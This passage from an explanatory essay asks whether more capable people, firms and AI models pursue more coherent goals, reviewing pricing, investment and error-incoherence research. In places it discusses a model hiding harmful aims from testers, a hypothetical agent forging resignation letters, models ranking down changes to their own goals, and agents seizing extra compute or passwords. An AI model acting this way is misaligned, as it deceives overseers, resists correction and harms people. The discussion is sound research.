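| Customers respond strongly to price | −2.81 | $1.55 |
| Customers respond less strongly | −2.22 | $1.82 |

The second price is 17 per cent higher than the first, but in practice such shops in the same chain had prices that differed by only 0.4 per cent on average. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by setting the best price in each shop. This is a lot in an industry where operating profit is about 3 per cent of revenue, by one estimate they cite.

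As a check, the researchers looked at 114 stores that moved from one chain to another in takeovers. The stores' prices quickly changed to match the new owner's, although the customers were much the same as before. From these changes, the researchers also estimated that customers respond less to lasting price differences than to weekly price changes, but that both responses vary between stores in a similar way.

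A chain with one price list is extremely uniform, so its failure differs from the shopper's reversals over bread and milk. It is more like that of the people in Choi and colleagues' experiment who were consistent but gave up money by always choosing the same account.

The chains may also have good reasons for charging uniform prices. Managers and consultants told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that customers might resent paying more than people in another town, which could cost a chain more in the long run than it gained. The other common explanation was inertia among managers, which the researchers suspected was more important. Hitsch and his co-authors (2021), who examined 17,184 stores, suggested that managers might be unable to estimate demand in each store precisely enough to set separate prices. If so, the extra profit predicted by economists' models would be hard to earn in practice.

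Chains set their overall price level roughly as the model predicts, but they adjust prices too little among their own shops. Between chains, average prices rise by about 4.2 per cent for every extra $10,000 of customers' income, compared with 0.47 per cent between shops in the same chain.

The same records allow a rough comparison of chains by size. The last column of the table below shows how much chains vary their prices between shops, as a share of the variation that would earn them the most.

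| Type of chain | Number of chains | Average stores per chain | Share of the best variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 64 | 147 | 9% |
| Mass merchandise | 5 | 658 | 20% |
| Drugstores | 4 | 2,494 | 23% |

The types with larger chains adjust more, but the last two rows cover only nine chains, and they sell different things. They also lose at least as much profit as the food chains. There is clearer evidence that size helps in the Texas spot market for electricity, where Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller (2008) found that large sellers' bids were close to the most profitable ones, while small sellers' bids were often far off. A large seller has more money at stake and can afford a team of specialists, so it may be better at this task without being better coordinated as a whole.

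### Investment across divisions

A company with several businesses has to decide how much to invest in each. Suppose it owns a software business, where each additional $1 million invested would create $1.5 million of value, and a printing business, where it would create $0.8 million. If headquarters moves $10 million from software to printing, the company gives up $7 million of value.

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, argued that headquarters is most likely to give money to a weak division when the company's divisions differ greatly in their resources and opportunities. It may do so to get the weak division's managers to cooperate with the rest of the company. When the divisions are similar, their model predicts that money will go to the ones with better opportunities.

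The researchers tested the prediction on 108,050 annual records for individual lines of business at American companies from 1979 to 1993. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), the NBER's summary of the working paper, reports that companies with several lines of business were worth 9.6 per cent less on average than comparable companies with one. Companies with more varied divisions made more transfers in the wrong direction and had lower values.

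If this is right, a company that takes on more kinds of work becomes worse at directing its money. Later researchers questioned both the discount and its cause. In *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (2002), José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia showed that companies that choose to diversify already differ from others before they do so, and that the discount shrinks or disappears after accounting for this. For example, a struggling company may buy a new business because its old one has poor prospects. In *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (2004), Belén Villalonga used more detailed records of what companies do and found that diversified companies were worth more than comparable undiversified ones.

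The evidence on transfers is also hard to interpret, because a division has no share price and researchers usually judge its opportunities by those of independent companies in the same industry. If the printing business in the example has just invented a much cheaper press, an investment in it will look like a mistake to anyone who knows only that printing companies are doing badly. Toni Whited argued in *Is It Inefficient Investment that Causes the Diversification Discount?* (2001) that errors of this kind could account for the apparent waste. Given these objections, the theory could still be true, but researchers can't conclude from the records that varied companies are generally worse at investing.

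### Management practices and performance

The best evidence that better-organized companies perform better comes from surveys of management. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone factory managers and ask open questions about how they monitored work, set targets and rewarded staff. The interviewers scored the answers without knowing how well the company was doing, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored. Companies with higher scores tended to be more productive and profitable, and were less likely to go out of business.

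Some of the questions come close to measuring unity of goals. An interviewer might ask whether the company's main targets lead to matching targets for each department and worker, and whether the workers understand them. The chair company whose sales and finance departments work against each other would score badly on such a question. But the total score also depends on other things, such as how the company promotes people or handles production faults, so a company can score high overall without everyone working towards one aim.

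Successful companies can afford better managers, which could explain the link between good management and performance. Bloom and colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), an experiment on Indian textile companies. They gave free consulting to randomly chosen factories and compared them with the others. The factories that got the advice adopted better practices, made fewer faulty goods, held less stock and became more productive. So better organization caused better results, at least in factories that were badly organized to begin with.

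Later surveys found that larger companies tend to have higher scores, which counts against the idea that organizations generally become more disorderly as they grow. The evidence is inconclusive because these surveys cover formal practices in a particular factory. A company could have excellent practices in each of 50 factories and still have no plan for how they fit together.

### Size, capability and survival

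A large company may be powerful because it has a lot of money, not because it uses that money well. Suppose one chain has 1,000 shops that each earn $200,000 a year, and another has 50 shops that each earn $240,000 because it sets every price perfectly. The first chain earns $200 million and the second $12 million, so the first could buy the second and impose its own prices on all 50 shops. If capability were measured by size, the first chain would count as more capable but less coherent, even though its careless pricing did not help it grow.

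Survival is no better as a measure. Competition had not driven the badly run Indian factories out of business, and American grocers can keep uniform prices for decades if their rivals do the same. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also included only chains that appeared in at least eight of the nine years of their data, which made the records easier to compare but left out many chains that closed early. Those chains may have set their prices even less carefully, or spent so much effort on local prices that they neglected the rest of the business.

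Researchers can use the records to compare a company's decisions with those that would earn it the most, and to compare similar companies with one another. They cannot use them to compare organizations directly with individuals, because the two rarely face the same decisions. For example, only an owner of several shops can set the wrong price difference between them, so a chain has more opportunities to be inconsistent than a single shop does, even if its managers are just as careful.

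There is also no good measure of an organization's capability that is independent of its coordination. Productivity and profit improve when departments stop undoing one another's work, so both partly measure coordination. To test whether growth makes companies less coherent, researchers would need to follow many companies from their first few employees, including those that fail, and record how often one part of a company reversed or duplicated the work of another. They could then compare Google now with Google when it had ten employees, and with companies that never grew beyond ten.

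## Direct measurements of coherence in AI systems

Researchers can restart an AI model and watch it make the same decision 30 times, which nobody can do with a company. They have measured whether a model repeats its mistakes, whether its choices fit one ranking of outcomes, and how long a task it can complete. Larger and newer models generally rank outcomes more consistently and complete longer tasks, but it isn't clear that their remaining mistakes have become more uniform. None of these measurements shows whether a model's activities serve one aim.

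### How error-incoherence works

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. They divided error into bias, which comes from a consistent mistake, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a question has three options, and A is correct. A perfect answer puts 1 on A and 0 on B and C. A model that answers B is off by 1 on both A and B, so its squared error, or Brier error, is 1² + 1² = 2. Another model that answers A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each has an average error of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Its average answer is 0.9 on A and 0.05 on each of the others, so its squared bias is 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015. The other 0.185 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.185 ÷ 0.2 = 0.925.

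| How often the model answers A, B and C | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.925 |
| One third each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 10%, 90%, 0% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The model that guesses at random scores 0.5, well below the model that is nearly always right, so a high score is not a sign of confusion. Overall accuracy doesn't determine the score either. Suppose one model answers each of ten questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, while another always answers nine correctly and gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. They are equally accurate, but the first scores 0.925 and the second scores 0.

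Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they put ten different sets of example questions before the real one and collected three attempts with each set, so the variance includes both the effect of changing the examples and the randomness in how a model produces text. They also let the most advanced models give a probability for each option, so that uncertainty could be recorded without a change of answer. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of error, but squared error showed the same patterns.

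The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also completed a safety questionnaire, which included questions such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

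In SWE-bench, the models tried to fix problems in real software, and automatic tests checked the result. Suppose a task has four tests and a model fails exactly one of them on each attempt. If it always fails the same test, its error-incoherence is 0. If it fails each of the four equally often, its error-incoherence is 0.75.

### Reasoning length and model size

Error-incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for all the tasks and all the advanced models, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding. One commenter thought the finding was trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect their consistent mistakes to increase at the same rate. Harder questions tend to take longer, so we cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by comparing different questions.

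The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same question, split into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts. Long reasoning may still not be the cause, since a model may write more when it has already run into trouble. When the researchers instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself increased error-incoherence, a larger budget should have raised it.

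The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while the Llama 3 models showed no such rise on the hardest questions. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions, and dismissed the increases in Qwen3 as noise. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

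A larger model may make fewer consistent mistakes and vary less than a smaller one, yet have higher error-incoherence. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, and a large one has 0.2 for each. The small model's error-incoherence is 33 per cent and the large model's is 50 per cent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the Qwen3 models grew.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. The researchers showed this with 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question. In the three-option example, averaging ten attempts by the model that is right 90 per cent of the time would cut its variance from 0.185 to 0.0185 and its error-incoherence from 0.925 to about 0.55. Averaging would not improve the model that always answers B. It also can't help much with irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

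### Small models that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained their own models to study agents with one known objective. They wrote a simple program that starts somewhere in a four-dimensional valley and takes small steps of equal length towards the lowest point. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each step. The transformers ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

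Here bias is the distance from the average end point to the bottom of the valley, and variance is how widely the end points are scattered. Both were lower in larger models, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

This measurement differs slightly from the others because its variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts. The transformers always took the step they assigned the highest probability, so a second attempt from the same point would have followed the same path.

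The critic objected that the small models missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they had a different aim. This is a serious objection if the experiment is meant to show how a model with the wrong goal would fail, because every model learned from examples of the right goal. A commenter replied that the experiment is still some evidence on whether models learn the right target before they become good at reaching targets. That seems fair, but the models were tiny and had only one goal, which their designers could write down exactly.

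### Objections to the measure, and a defence

A model with almost no error can still have an incoherence score close to 1. The critic gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why anyone should find its "incoherence" reassuring. Such a model would do almost exactly what its testers wanted, though it might behave differently outside the tests.

Another commenter objected that varied behaviour is often the best behaviour. Choosing at random is perfect play in rock-paper-scissors, but if any single move is scored as "correct", a player who chooses each move a third of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5, while one who always plays the same wrong move scores 0. Poker players have to vary their bluffs for the same reason, and the commenter added that a language model that wrote the same story every time would be useless for fiction. The objection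 doesn't undermine the results on science questions, where only one answer is right, but anyone applying the measure to bargaining, competition or creative work must first decide which variation counts as error.

A model could also act purposefully within each attempt but differently across attempts. Suppose an AI agent has to cut a company's costs. On one attempt it cancels the fire insurance, and on another it dismisses the night guards and forges their resignation letters. It would score as incoherent because its mistakes vary, even though it carried out each plan methodically.

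The critic's most important objection was that the research assumes models don't deceive their testers. A model that hid a harmful aim during testing would answer correctly except for ordinary mistakes, which would probably look random. Such a model would also gain nothing by answering wrongly on most of the tests. For example, a question about organic chemistry may reveal a misunderstanding of chemistry, but a model that wanted money or power would answer it as well as it could.

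The safety questionnaire comes closer to testing aims. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this question because its answers were among the most variable in the set. The switching suggests that Sonnet 4 had no firm position on that question, but a questionnaire answer is weak evidence of what a model would do if someone tried to disconnect it.

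The researchers also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines what it does next, or how likely each next step is. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems consistently optimize one fixed objective. The critic replied, in a passage written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare. Developers don't pick systems at random, and training found the ones that write English. The researchers' stronger argument is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. How much they accumulate depends on how well models learn to detect and fix their own mistakes.

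In the discussion, a commenter defended the research by arguing that a very skilled model with the wrong goal would fail in the same way each time, because it could work out what served that goal and would usually have no reason to act at random. The commenter's example was a program that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin. If capable models fail inconsistently, that is some evidence that their failures come from confusion rather than from skilful pursuit of the wrong goal.

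The critic was not persuaded, because a deceptive model could look friendly and inconsistent while being measured. The evidence does favour the defence, but it will stay weak until researchers use tasks in which a wrong goal would change the answer.

A member of the research team conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for machines much more intelligent than people. The team member also said they had not studied how few errors a model makes overall or whether the errors in a single attempt are related. Hägele and colleagues called what they measured "incoherence" in the conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. Their summary now describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent, though the revised abstract keeps the claim that larger models are more incoherent in several settings.

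### Budget choices by language models

Economists have also given language models the experiments they use to test people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. The pairs of goods were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times and gave similar tasks to 347 Americans. The table shows average scores on the Afriat index, where 1 means that all 25 choices fit one utility function.

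| Choice | People, usual format | Model, usual format | Model, prices reworded | Model, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the usual format, the model was more consistent than people. The researchers then stated prices as points per unit of a good instead of units per point. The model's consistency scores fell sharply, even though the budgets were the same. They also fell when the model had to pick one of 11 combinations instead of any point on the budget. These changes made people less consistent too, but the drop was smaller.

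GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but the experiment still shows why one high score is not enough to establish coherence. A shopper who wants a certain mixture of meat and tomatoes should want it whether the label gives pounds per dollar or dollars per pound. The model's near-perfect score may have depended on the format being familiar. Chen and colleagues suggested that in unfamiliar formats it might follow patterns common in written text, such as an equal split.

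Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviewed later tests of this kind and noted that budgets with only two goods are a limited test of a language model. He described a study in which giving models roles such as biotechnology expert or economist made their choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise found that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and noted that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. A language model can play different roles in different conversations, so Andrews recommended checking consistency only within one role.

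In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering obeyed the axioms of expected utility more consistently than models that answer straight away. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, because that finding comes mostly from comparing long and short reasoning by the same model, rather than comparing models that reason with models that don't.

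### One ranking of 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that capable models have consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025). The researchers asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

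They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x had an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model preferred x to y was

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula becomes Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

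A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Random choices between pairs of three outcomes would be circular a quarter of the time, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. As models became more capable, the value they placed on a lottery also came closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. These results support the idea that capability brings consistency much more strongly than the weak correlations between intelligence and consistency in people do.

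The models' free answers only partly reflected these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, without listing the options. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This share rose with model size.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger amount later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and that such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. They took this to mean that the models put considerable weight on the distant future. But someone who discounts hyperbolically may plan to wait for a larger payment and then take the smaller one when it becomes available. If models acted on these preferences over time, the larger ones might rank outcomes more consistently and still repeatedly abandon their plans. The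 experiment can't show whether they would, because the models made all their choices at one time.

Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed. This is consistent with Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will protect their goals. However, the models only stated this preference in answer to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues did not claim that they actively resist such changes.

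### Newer tests of the same claim

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. Rankings fitted to some of the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back. Size made little difference at this level. Qwen3.5-9B, with about 9 billion parameters, scored 93.6 per cent, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4 per cent. The study also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a model may consistently say it prefers an outcome without working harder to get it.

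A single ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still misdescribe its preferences. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with the same random noise for every option, it would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on several models and sets of questions, including dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Every combination of model and question set violated it by more than chance would explain.

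Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. A model like this would resemble the three councillors with an empty plot. Suppose it uses Ann's, Ben's and Cara's rankings a third of the time each. It will choose the library over the park, the park over the car park, and the car park over the library, each about 67 per cent of the time. Its preferences will form a circle even though each ranking is consistent.

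This result does not fully refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. A model might almost always choose A over B but vary so widely in how it rates C that it chooses A over C only slightly more than half the time. A model with a single ranking can therefore break the condition. The result does show that a low rate of circular choices is too easy a test. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses an easy standard, which requires a model's choices between moral principles to follow a single ranking at least half the time, and a harder one, which requires at least 90 per cent.

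A model's stated preferences may differ from what it does when its choices have consequences, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 leading models perform the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. This trend may be partly because weaker models were less attentive to the tasks, just as inattentive people do worse in economists' experiments.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models' revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices, described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined how question format changes the difference between stated and revealed preferences.

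Numerical judgments are less consistent than rankings. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $40 for a lamp and $60 for a chair, it should also estimate that the customer would pay $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could reproduce the answers to questions like these. The questions were about other people's preferences, so the finding concerns models' judgments, not their own choices. It is still a problem for anyone who wants an AI agent to shop or negotiate on their behalf.

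*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps reconcile these results. It tested several models for transitivity and other conditions of rational choice, and it distinguishes consistency about economic content from insensitivity to economically irrelevant features. For example, a model can rank investments consistently in one page layout but rank them differently when the layout changes.

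Developers might be able to train much of this inconsistency away. Andrews proposed giving models large numbers of invented choices during training and penalizing answers that don't fit any utility function. Developers wouldn't have to choose a particular utility function, so the method could make a model more consistent without improving its aims. He also described research in which training models to make accurate forecasts reduced contradictions between their forecasts, although the training did not target contradictions. This is evidence that greater skill can make models somewhat more consistent. But if developers also train for consistency directly, comparing old and new models will no longer show how much of the improvement in consistency came from greater ability.

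### Staying on a task

The research organization METR measures AI models by their 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

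In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The trend towards longer tasks is clear, but METR can no longer precisely measure the horizons of the most capable models.

One commenter on the critical reply to Hägele and colleagues thought this progress made it ridiculous to suggest that more capable agents are less coherent. However, time horizons are based on successes, while error-incoherence describes the remaining failures. Suppose an old model fails 60 of 100 long tasks, 30 through the same misunderstanding and 30 through scattered slips. A newer model fails only 20, 4 through the misunderstanding and 16 through slips. The newer model is much better at long tasks, but scattered slips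 cause 80 per cent of its failures, up from 50 per cent.

A long horizon also doesn't require a lasting goal. Suppose a task fails as soon as the model gets one step wrong. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right will complete a task of 69 steps about half the time, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If it gets 99.9 per cent right, it will complete a task of about 693 steps equally often. Making a tenth as many mistakes lengthens the horizon tenfold, even if the model's aims haven't changed. Real models can also correct some of their mistakes, which lengthens the horizon further.

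In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether agents keep their goals. They gave each agent an explicit goal, then put it in situations that encouraged a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, but all the agents drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text, so an agent may start to pursue a different goal because it has been acting as if it had that goal.

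These agents are much less capable than the models of late 2026, and the amount of drift may have changed a great deal since. Even an agent that never drifted would show only that it can keep a goal someone else gave it. A model might work for 16 hours on a tax program and then for 16 hours on a poem without having any purpose that connects them.

Researchers would have to look across tasks to test for unity of goals. They could give a model thousands of unrelated jobs, such as booking flights, repairing software and summarizing medical records, and include in each a chance to gain something the job didn't require, such as extra computing time or access to a password. If the model's mistakes had no consistent direction, they would sometimes gain it these things and sometimes lose them. A model with one overall aim might make few mistakes in any single job, but across jobs its mistakes would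 tend to gain it more computing time and access.

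## What the human and organizational evidence implies about capable AI

Anyone who uses people and organizations to predict how coherent AI will be needs four premises, which the two sides of the disagreement specify differently.

| Premise | Version that predicts unified goals | Version that predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and coherence are related in a certain way in people and organizations | People with higher test scores choose slightly more consistently | Scientists judge cleverer creatures and organizations to be less coherent |
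| The cause is something about intelligence in general | Intelligent agents can notice and correct their own mistakes | Intelligent agents are complex and have many possible projects |
| AI systems share that cause | They can examine and rewrite themselves | They are complex, and people use them for many purposes |
| The coherence observed is the kind that predictions about AI's objectives concern | Consistent choices are a sign of one overall aim | A reputation for disorder is a sign that there is no overall aim |

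If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The conclusion could still be right for some other reason.

### From people and organizations to a general rule

The experiments on people support the prediction of unified goals only weakly. If the correlation between ability and choice consistency is 0.2, and the relationship stays linear far above the human range, an AI ten standard deviations more able than the average person would be two standard deviations more consistent, a level that about 2 per cent of people already reach. If the true correlation is 0.4 and measurement error has halved it, the AI would be as consistent as the top person in about 30,000. Neither level is close to supercoherence. The relationship may not stay linear so far from the data, but without that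 assumption we can infer very little about such an AI from the data.

If ability had a strong effect on coherence, the differences between people should be large enough to reveal it, although short reasoning tests may be too crude to detect those differences. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) considered whether people differ too little in intelligence for its effect on worldly success to show. She doubted this because people differ a lot, at least in chess. The best players are about 2,000 Elo points above the worst, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random.

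The evidence for the opposite prediction is also weak. The survey's raters disagreed about what coherence is, and records of firms don't clearly show that larger firms are less consistent.

Even a clear pattern among humans and organizations would extend to AI only if it had a general cause. A person's conflicting desires come partly from hormones, which change what people want regardless of their plans. A council's inconsistency can come from voting, and a company's from departments with separate targets. Such different mechanisms can have similar results without a shared cause, so the similarity doesn't show that intelligence itself causes incoherence. A more plausible general cause is that capable agents have more options, and so more ways to choose badly. This should apply to AI as well, but it would lead to more missed opportunities, not more conflict between goals.

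Self-correction is the most plausible general reason why more capable agents would have more coherent goals. Omohundro called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and noted that people already spent about $8 billion a year on it. *AI prediction case study 5* found that his argument fits humans badly. Financial traders may come closest to maximizing expected utility, but only at work. People don't often try to become more rational, and many reject high-powered careers. Some avoid learning on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who thought it made people fitter to serve Satan. People who don't seek self-improvement are evidence against Omohundro's thesis if those who do are evidence for it.

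Omohundro could answer that people can't rewrite their brains. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes already wants to be more consistent, and would probably delete the craving if she could. This is a reasonable defence, but it means we can learn little from humans about a system that can edit itself.

### Evolution, schools, markets and AI training

AI systems will share the causes of human coherence or incoherence only if similar processes shape them. The table compares four such processes.

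| Process | What it favours | Disorder that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Animals that leave descendants | Conflicting desires, if the animal still reproduces |
| Schooling | Pupils who pass tests in separate subjects | Knowledge that pupils never connect, and whatever they do outside school |
| Markets | Firms that do at least as well as their rivals | Waste that all the rivals share |
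| AI training | Systems that predict text, satisfy graders and finish tasks | Anything that doesn't affect the score |

None of these processes selects directly for having one aim. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but people want food, sex, company and respect, and many use contraception.

One commenter on the 2023 survey suggested replacing "intelligence" in the usual arguments about AI with general competence, defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. Developers train AI systems to get things done, so they select for both. A clever but disorganized system would lose customers to better-organized rivals, and might not do well in training. This seems right about whatever coherence the tasks require, but a model's score would be the same however many further aims it had, if any.

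Sohl-Dickstein gave two reasons why a model need not pursue a single objective even if it was trained on one. First, people use the finished model for work that differs from its training, where the original objective no longer applies. Second, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, usually has no fixed objective, because the system learns partly from out-of-date records of its own behaviour and often alongside other models that are also changing.

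A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that AI develops very differently from humans and animals, so the survey's trend may not extend to AI. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to the argument that AI will become more consistent because clever people are more consistent.

Grace called a machine a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards a goal without consistently maximizing a utility function. She thinks every real goal-directed system is one, because perfect maximization would take an impossible amount of computation. Her examples range from a thermostat to a system that would influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

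Grace imagines a robot in between that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house very well. But unless one of its reflexes led it to reconsider its own design, it would never start making itself more coherent.

Customers may prefer machines like this. If a maximizer tends to cause harm whenever its owner slightly misstates the goal, owners have a reason to buy something less ambitious. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A commenter on her post replied that an AI told to be the best possible investor will make more money than one told to behave like a human investor. Both could be right about different industries. An investment fund can measure its results every day and gains from surprising ideas, while a hospital pharmacy mostly wants every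 prescription filled as written.

Developers can also run a thousand copies of a model on the same task, retrain it on its mistakes and replace every copy in use. This should make incoherence that shows up in tests much easier to remove from AI systems than from people or companies.

Repeated editing won't necessarily produce one goal, though. A company might train a model to finish its work, obey customers, be polite, admit uncertainty and refuse to help anyone make weapons. Each requirement is sensible, like the duties lawmakers give public agencies, but someone still has to decide what the model should do when the requirements conflict.

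### Groups of AI agents

A company might use thousands of copies of a model on one project, and such a group would avoid some of the problems of human organizations. Ann, Ben and Cara's votes formed a circle because they ranked a library, a park and a car park differently, whereas three copies with the same ranking would agree in every vote.

The judges' contradiction is harder to avoid, because it came from different beliefs, and copies that have read different documents may reach different conclusions. The copies can exchange documents much faster than judges can. But if there is too much for any one copy to read, they still need a rule for combining their opinions, and List and Pettit proved limits on what any such rule can do.

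Copies of a model might also be better than people at combining what they know. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") describes corporations as artificial intelligences with humans as components. It argues that they are good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at adding up small correlations. If 200 shop assistants each hear one complaint about a kettle that overheats, it may be that none of them reports it. Two hundred copies of a model could record every complaint in one place and notice the pattern the same day.

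Sharing information doesn't remove conflicts between targets. Omohundro noted that when a whole system behaves irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each rational. Suppose a shop trains one AI agent to close as many customer complaints as possible and another to keep refunds low. The first offers refunds because they end conversations quickly, and the second cancels them. The agents conflict just as sales and finance did at the chair company, even if both began as copies of the same model.

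A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to be good at working together on long projects to get anything useful done. People who build aircraft also have to work together well, but they lead separate lives outside work. A group of AI agents could likewise cooperate closely on a project without sharing any larger purpose.

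A system could also have coherent parts without being coherent as a whole. Another commenter, writing about the 2023 survey, suggested that one large system might run several activities that each looked supercoherent, alongside others that were more exploratory. The system's lack of a single overall goal would do little to protect someone who got in the way of one of those supercoherent activities.

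### Arguments from exploitation and self-improvement

Omohundro's main argument for consistency doesn't depend on evidence from humans. He argues that other agents can profit from circular preferences, as the dean did from the academic's, so markets and natural selection tend to remove such flaws.

But competitors create pressure to fix only the flaws they are currently exploiting. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every flaw that anyone could ever exploit, and to remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. In the limit, it would behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

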